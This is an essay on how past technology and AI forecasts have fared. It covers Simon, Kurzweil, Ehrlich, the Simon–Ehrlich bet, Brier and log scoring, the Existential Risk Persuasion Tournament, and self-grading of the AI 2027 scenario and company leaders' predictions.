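In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. None of this had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially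 solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

Quoting only Simon and Minsky makes the field look more hopeful than it was, because other researchers were more cautious. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Almost none of them expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within ten years, and the most popular answer was more than fifty years. Michie also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

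In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Households still pay for metered electricity, so the forecast was wrong even if, as some people think, Strauss meant nuclear fusion and not the fission reactors of his day. In the same speech he predicted that the next generation would know great regional famines only as history, a forecast that is rarely quoted but was much closer to the truth.

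### Kurzweil's predictions and who graded them

Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns Andreessen borrowed, published long lists of predictions with dates. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and claimed 86 percent accuracy by counting the first two groups as correct. "Essentially correct" meant that he thought the prediction was only a few years from coming true. He also read his own words generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this as true partly because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves.

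Other graders were much harsher. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions in the same book into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to mark them. Of their marks, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. The predictions for 2019 did worse, with almost three false marks for every true one, as Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The software engineer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 4 out of 59 correct, or 7 percent. These outside graders used different lists and standards, but none of their results were close to 86 percent.

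Some of the failed predictions concern the changes that matter most to the upside argument. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he had moved the date to 2029. He also wrote in 2001 that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, found that between 2002 and 2024 growth passed 3.5 percent only in 2004, early in the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

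Kurzweil explains the missing growth by arguing that GDP leaves out most of the value of smartphones and free online services. He has a point, since people would pay a lot to keep some of these. But a prediction of abundance is much harder to disprove if the forecaster can switch from measured income to unmeasured benefits after the fact.

Kurzweil has made accurate predictions too. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He has also long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Many people thought that date absurdly early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's date no longer looks absurd, although a bet he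 made on the question in 2002 sets a harder test, with two-hour interviews.

### Famine, collapse and grey goo

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed several million people that decade, but harvests grew faster than population. The world's death rate fell from about 13 per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to under 10 by 1990.

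Like Kurzweil, Ehrlich revised the dates of his predictions. Luu notes that a later edition changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s", and that Ehrlich eventually denied having made predictions. Ehrlich also once said that he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000 (quoted in The Spectator Australia, 2023). If he really thought England had only a 50 percent chance of lasting three more decades, he understood the country very poorly, although losing one even-money bet proves little about a forecaster's judgement.

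*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is harder to judge. It used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to produce several scenarios. In the standard one, growth stops during the twenty-first century, and industry and population then fall steeply. The book also includes a table showing how long resources would last if consumption kept growing. Known reserves of gold would run out by 1981 and those of oil by 1992. With five times the reserves, gold would last until about 2001 and oil until about 2022. Critics often say that the book predicted the world would run out by the earlier dates. Meadows and colleagues didn't present any of these dates as forecasts, though even the later one for gold would have been wrong.

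In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the scenarios with thirty years of data and found that the world had stayed close to the standard one. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in a 2021 paper and found that two other scenarios fitted best. One has twice the natural resources of the standard scenario and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other has very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. These comparisons show that the model projected several decades of growth roughly correctly, but they are weak evidence for a collapse because the scenarios had hardly begun to diverge by 2020.

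The engineer Eric Drexler gave an early warning about self-replicating nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. They would make goods very cheap and cure diseases, but escaped replicators might consume all living things, a danger that became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine in 2000.

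In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that factories would not need free-living replicators and that nobody was likely to build one by accident. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes seem to have agreed. Their median estimate of the chance that a nanotechnology accident would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.5 percent, a tenth of their estimate for nanotechnology weapons. Nobody has built Drexler's machines, so neither the abundance nor the disaster has arrived. His warning was conditional and had no date, so it can't yet be counted as a failure or a success.

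### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Unlike Ehrlich, the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to make resources more plentiful as population grew, and he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren accepted on 29 September 1980. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and they would pay him if it cost less.

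*Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that the real price of the basket fell by 36 percent over the decade, even though the world's population grew by more than 800 million. Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07, about 36 percent of $1,000 adjusted for ten years of inflation. Simon had originally proposed a stake of $10,000, which would have cost his opponents over $5,000 more.

For years, people cited Julian Simon's bet with Paul Ehrlich as proof that scarcity was a myth. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski 2009) reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 percent of the 98 periods, with an average gain of 10.5 percent. With 25-year periods, he would have won 59 percent of 83. The decade of the actual bet, which began in 1980, was among his fifteen worst.

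The 98 periods overlap heavily and contain only about ten separate decades, so 61 percent is only a rough estimate. Earlier researchers who looked only at separate decades found that Simon would have won five out of ten by large margins. The results since 1980 also depend on the metal, so Simon's win was at least partly luck. Kirchner reports in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that by 2024 copper and chromium cost more in real terms than when the men made their bet, while the other metals he checked cost less.

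Simon might have lost his bet with Ehrlich if it had started in a different year, but Ehrlich's famine forecast would still have been wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) argues that the real dispute was about scarcity and living standards, and that metal prices were only a convenient stand-in. Copper can become expensive because mines are running out or because many more people can afford electrical wiring. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, and each man preferred measures on which he expected to win.

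### Three reviews of many predictions

Famous predictions are a biased sample, so several researchers have tried to grade whole collections. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single year each. Many of the dates were more than fifty years apart. About a third of these predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. A popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death fit the data poorly. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

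The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts did no better than anyone else. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this came from a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction as one recording who was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54 percent of those from researchers working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those from other AI researchers. People who expect general AI soon are probably more likely to choose to work on it.

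Their comparison with past failures is also weaker than it sounds. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times had a similar spread to those of the rest. But human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction of an earlier date was on the list of failures, and the list couldn't show whether someone who had named 2029 would be wrong.

Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict events decades ahead. He commissioned the research group Arb to grade predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, searched it for predictions and hired people to grade them. Karnofsky then counted the predictions about events at least thirty years away.

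| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous ones | Success rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky concluded that the overall record was mediocre but far from hopeless. He cited a similar result for *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45 percent of its forecasts proved accurate. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident, because he read them as claiming 90 to 95 percent certainty.

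Luu reached a much more negative conclusion about forecasters' accuracy. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. Kurzweil scored 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others were too vague to score. Luu attributes the poor results to forecasters applying one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood. He looked at pessimists more briefly and thought they were no more accurate and made the same mistakes in the opposite direction.

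Much of the disagreement between Karnofsky and Luu is about how to score predictions. Karnofsky leaves out near misses, while Luu counts them as wrong. Counting every item in the table's ambiguous column as a miss would lower Asimov's score from 44 to 35 percent. Luu also points out that Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could disprove.

Luu and Karnofsky also interpret the marks for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions differently. Luu averages the volunteers' marks for each prediction and rates only 3 of the 105 as plainly true. But averaging pulls marks towards the middle, and by the same method only 32 are plainly false. Luu is right that Karnofsky was generous, but his own figure of 3 percent is too harsh.

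A hit rate means little unless you know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets when Luu wrote, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. That is a sound way to win bets, but someone who bets this way will never be the first to predict a real upheaval.

People who predicted little change have also been wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and the first reactor ran nine years later. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41 percent of the 123 people who answered said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to Müller and Bostrom. Another 41 percent said it would take more than fifty years.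 Neither answer has been proved wrong, but both look much less likely to be right than they did then.

### What people remember and what warnings prevent

A failed prediction of flying cars is more memorable than a correct prediction that cars would still have wheels, so people remember forecasters as less accurate than they were. Forecasters who list only their correct predictions create the opposite impression. Full lists like Arb's correct both biases, provided the compilers choose the predictions before they know which ones came true.

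Such lists also include some successes. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, and he was roughly right. Among the warnings of disaster, many projections of global warming were also accurate. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 that scientists had made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the temperatures that followed, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for actual emissions. Moore and the climate modellers had measured the process they were forecasting, while Ehrlich and Kurzweil often extended a curve beyond anything they had measured.

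A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power grids and hospitals might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong.

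People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little fared almost as well as those that had done a lot. The software engineer Martyn Thomas replied that engineers had found and fixed many faults that would have caused serious damage. Countries that prepared less also relied less on computers, and could use software that others had already repaired. Both men could be right about different systems, since a bank probably had to repair its central records but probably didn't need to replace every old office computer.

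The ozone layer is a clearer case. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it. Later measurements confirmed the damage, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. The worst forecasts of ozone loss shouldn't count as errors, because the phase-out changed the outcome.

Ehrlich can't defend his famine forecast by saying that the disaster was prevented. He had written that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so he had already ruled out a rescue by better farming. A forecaster who wants credit for preventing a disaster should say beforehand what would prevent it. People who promise abundance can similarly blame regulators or timid investors when it doesn't arrive. They too should say beforehand what would count as an obstacle, because otherwise nobody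 will be able to tell whether their prediction was obstructed or simply wrong.

### Why no extinction forecast can score a success

Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction, so a success rate of zero does not measure the forecasters' skill. Survival is still evidence against them, but its strength depends on how confident each forecaster was. If three people put the chance of human extinction by some date at 99 percent, 10 percent and 0.1 percent, they put the chance of survival at 1 percent, 90 percent and 99.9 percent. If humanity survives past that date, the odds shift against the first person by a factor of about 100 relative to the third, and against the second by a factor of only about 1.1.

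If the same three people had forecast abundance and it failed to arrive, the arithmetic would be the same. But if abundance did arrive, the person who said 10 percent would gain a hundredfold in credibility relative to the person who said 0.1 percent. A cautious forecaster of extinction can never gain credibility this way, however well founded the forecast was, because no one would be left to score it.

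Warnings of extinction can still be tested, because people who give them usually expect other things to happen first, such as AI systems gaining particular abilities or people failing to control them, and anyone can check those. Forecasts of abundance also need intermediate tests. Kurzweil's objections to the growth statistics show that people may disagree about whether abundance has arrived, even when everyone is alive to judge.

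### How much less to trust the next prediction

Suppose someone gives a new technology a 5 percent chance of transforming the world within twenty years, then hears a futurist predict that it will. If futurists are four times as likely to make this prediction about technologies that do transform the world as about those that don't, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 17 percent. If, judging by their record, they are equally likely to make it in both cases, the estimate should stay at 5 percent.

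It shouldn't fall below 5 percent, though. A smoke alarm that goes off every morning gives no information about whether the house is safe. Similarly, the failures of Ehrlich and Kurzweil are a reason to ignore a similar forecaster's confidence, but not to believe the opposite of the forecast or to ignore evidence that people can check for themselves, such as a measurement of what an AI system can do.

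Readers should heavily discount a new prediction, hopeful or fearful, if it gives a confident date, relies on one big idea and comes from someone who never explains past misses. They should discount it much less if the person making it has measured the process behind it. Most predictions about advanced AI fall between these extremes, because researchers can measure how fast the systems improve but have far less evidence about what societies will do with them. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests a similar pattern in the past, with futurists often right about what would become technically possible, too hopeful about when, and poor at foreseeing the social consequences.

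A prediction can also miss its date and still come true later. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast looks more and more like a case of this, because AI has moved towards the machines he described. Ehrlich's famine does not, because harvests rose and population growth slowed after 1968. But Simon's forecast was about what machines would be able to do. Even if it comes true in full, it won't show whether such machines will make people rich or kill them.

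## How forecasts about AI since 2021 have scored

Herbert Simon, Ehrlich and Kurzweil rarely gave probabilities for their predictions, so graders could only mark them right or wrong. Many people who have made forecasts about AI since 2021 gave probabilities, so graders can also measure how close each probability was to the outcome.

### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Lower is again better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.69, and the score has no upper limit.

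In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given this a probability of 2.3 percent, and experts on AI had given it 8.6 percent. Their Brier scores are

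(1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84,

and their logarithmic scores are

−ln 0.023 = 3.77 and −ln 0.086 = 2.45.

Both groups did much worse than a coin toss. Their Brier scores were about equally bad, but the experts did better on the logarithmic score because they thought the result was nearly four times as likely as the other group did.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most for very unlikely events. Suppose one person gives an event a chance of 1 in 1,000, another gives it 1 in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 13.8. If the event doesn't happen, both people score close to zero under either rule.

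Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30 percent chance and says so has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Saying 60 percent to get attention, or 0 percent to sound sober, worsens the expected score to 0.30. The Brier score penalises alarm, hype and complacency equally when they distort the stated probability by the same amount.

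### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other sources. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The table adds the medians for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

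| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This is only weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because predicting other forecasters' answers is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

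In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find it hard to explain why the discussion changed so few minds if participants were patiently weighing evidence. This is easier to explain if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

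The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end. Question wording is another problem. When the institute surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent if it asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million if it asked for odds. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less suggestible than the public, which is likely, but the organisers hadn't tested this. Even a much smaller effect could account for part of the gap between 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

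Despite that gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats.

### What the first 38 results showed

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The groups had given the probabilities below to what happened on four questions about AI. The first three questions concern tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

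| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results aren't independent, since faster progress in AI would push them all the same way. Multiplying their ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, which would shift the odds by a factor of about 65 towards the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters', therefore overstates the evidence. The superforecasters seem to have made one large error, underestimating the speed of AI progress, that affected all four answers.

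Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, though they had been too pessimistic about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, sixty times the actual amount. These forecasts therefore don't show a general tendency to overrate or underrate new technology that one could correct for.

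Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual superforecasters and experts did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no such evidence for the trend rule.

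The institute hoped to learn whose views on extinction deserve more trust, so it compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero. Accuracy may still matter for judging extinction, but a modest relationship would have been hard to detect because participants differed little in accuracy and many questions concerned rare events that predictably didn't happen. For now, these scores aren't grounds for dismissing either the people who worry about AI or the people who don't.

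The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI progress explains only part of their low estimate of extinction risk. When the organisers asked them to assume that very advanced AI arrives by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled to about 1 percent, still well below the experts' 3 percent.

### Extending a trend is different from expecting no change

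No forecaster can achieve perfect accuracy, so economists have long compared forecasters with mechanical rules. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, treated simple extrapolation as a more realistic standard for judging business forecasts. The choice of rule makes little difference for quantities that change slowly. For example, extending the trend in France's population gives nearly the same forecast for next year as assuming no change.

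For AI, assuming no change and extending the trend give very different forecasts. METR's time horizon for software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. Assuming no change gives the same figure for November 2026. Extending the trend since 2019, a doubling every seven months, gives about seven hours, and extending the faster trend since 2024, a doubling every four months, gives 32 hours. By contrast, direct capture of carbon dioxide had barely grown by 2024, so a forecast of no change would have been almost perfect.

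Simple rules, which beat clever people in the tournament, forecast both that AI capability will keep improving very fast and that the American economy will keep growing at about 2 percent a year. People who expect AI to change little sometimes cite the tournament as support, but it will be hard for both trends to continue if AI systems become able to do most work. Someone has to judge which trend will break, because a mechanical rule can't. Neither rule forecasts an intelligence explosion, which would require AI capability to improve faster than its current trend.

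### Benchmark contests and surveys of AI researchers

In an earlier test of AI forecasting, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, held a contest in which paid forecasters predicted scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. The results, which he published in August 2021, showed that they expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from about 7 percent to 52 percent by 2025. Steinhardt found this startlingly bold and doubted that his own forecast range would have reached 50 percent. In the summer of 2022, a Google model scored 50.3 percent, close to the forecast for 2025 and far above the forecast of about 13 percent for 2022.

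The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, but they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Steinhardt worried that capability had improved faster than forecast while a safety property had improved more slowly. If this pattern held generally, it would support the argument for catastrophe more than the argument for utopia, but one robustness test for image classifiers can't show that it does.

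In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared his own forecasts for the second year with those of several other groups. Progress on the benchmarks was again faster than forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI experts underestimated this progress even more than the professional forecasters did, whereas in the 2022 tournament the experts did better.

In 2025, forecasts no longer erred in only one direction. Respondents to a survey at the start of that year expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, to reach 88 percent by December, but it reached 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. In 2026, progress again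 exceeded forecasts. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March, the full-year forecast she had made in January for software tasks was already clearly too cautious.

Large surveys of AI researchers ask about more distant events. Katja Grace and her co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey one year earlier. The date for the full automation of all jobs moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. In the earlier survey, in mid-2022, respondents thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay.

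Nobody can score the 2047 forecast yet, but the size of the revision is informative. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If a group's dates keep moving earlier, its earlier dates were probably too late, and people could have predicted the shift. One revision of 13 years isn't enough to establish such a pattern, especially since different researchers answered in each year.

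The answers also contradict each other. A machine that outperforms people at every task could do every job, yet the researchers put full automation 69 years after the arrival of such machines. Some of that gap could reflect slow adoption, but in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that wording alone can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years. They also say too few forecasts in the field have been settled to show who is well calibrated.

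### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts of upheaval because its storyline contains dated numbers. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also written an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says a reader could mistake that forecast for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge. One of the 2021 forecast's misses was AI propaganda, which has been less effective than Kokotajlo feared.

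*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's first review of its own scenario, found that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
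| Lead of the top American company over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on several choices. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The length of coding tasks grew at almost exactly the pace predicted by one version of the forecasters' model, but at only two thirds of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. They disclosed all this and released a spreadsheet, which makes their self-grading much more useful than Kurzweil's.

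In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They thought the scenario's chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had been very accurate. The next chapter, in which China's government merges its AI projects and gives them priority, had not come true, and they named public attention to AI as the biggest error in the numbers. The technical forecasts have therefore been more accurate than the political ones.

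Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI itself was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. In February, AI's help to researchers had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Either that help increased abruptly or one of the estimates is badly wrong. An error that large is possible, because METR's range for the total speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.

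Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4 percent. If the 1.7 figure is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score for their Mathematical Olympiad forecast. People who expected an intelligence explosion and people who were sceptical of one had both underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

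The authors moved their forecast dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would take until at least 2070. By November all the authors thought that a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms the best human researchers without human help, would probably arrive in 2027. They were right to respond to evidence, but a date that can move by years in three months needs wide error bars.

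None of this grading is evidence about how the story ends, because revenue, benchmarks and the speed of research all come before the story splits into different endings.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. A similar review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind, but they have remained competitive.

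### Dated claims by company leaders

The heads of AI companies also make predictions with deadlines, usually without probabilities. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. By September that was false for programmers in general. Amodei later said it was true of many teams at Anthropic and at some other companies. That was an impressive change in how those teams worked, but most listeners had understood him to be making a much broader claim.

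Anthropic has also predicted that what Amodei calls powerful AI will arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction specific enough to check and put the chance at about 6 percent. As of early December 2026, the prediction is still open, with only months left. AI has met part of Amodei's definition in mathematics, but the definition also covers most other relevant fields. Redwood's forecast will have a Brier score of 0.88 if powerful AI arrives on time and 0.004 if it doesn't. Anthropic's prediction can't be scored either way because the company never gave a probability.

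Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within a year or two. At the end of 2025, AI could win a mathematics medal but often failed at a day's ordinary office work, so the one-year forecast was wrong. The two-year mark passed in April 2026, and that forecast also looks wrong unless "smarter" refers only to certain subjects. Musk's forecast about driverless cars is easier to score. In July 2025 he said that Tesla would probably offer driverless rides to half the American population by the end of the year. In December it was offering them in only two metropolitan areas, Austin and San Francisco.

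Other claims are harder to score. Sam Altman has said that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he gave no date in the statement economists usually quote, so it can never be proven wrong. Amodei was more precise when he suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. That forecast can be checked in 2030, but because he said only that this "could" happen, lower unemployment would not prove him wrong.

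Company leaders' missed forecasts show that a predicted date is a poor substitute for a probability. An investor deciding whether to pay for a data centre needs to know whether "probably next year" means a 55 percent chance or a 95 percent chance. The misses don't show that leaders are always too hopeful, since AI revenue and mathematical ability grew faster than most outsiders expected.

### What economists expect even if progress is rapid

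Forecasts of AI's abilities support the upside argument only if those abilities turn into wealth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated abilities from wealth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

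Participants first divided their probability among three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of one-day freelance programming jobs. In the moderate one, it can do almost all five-day jobs of that kind. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely anyone would use it.

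On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. They then forecast economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The table combines the two groups of AI specialists, as the study mostly does.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly growth in the late 2040s | The same, if progress is rapid |
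|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
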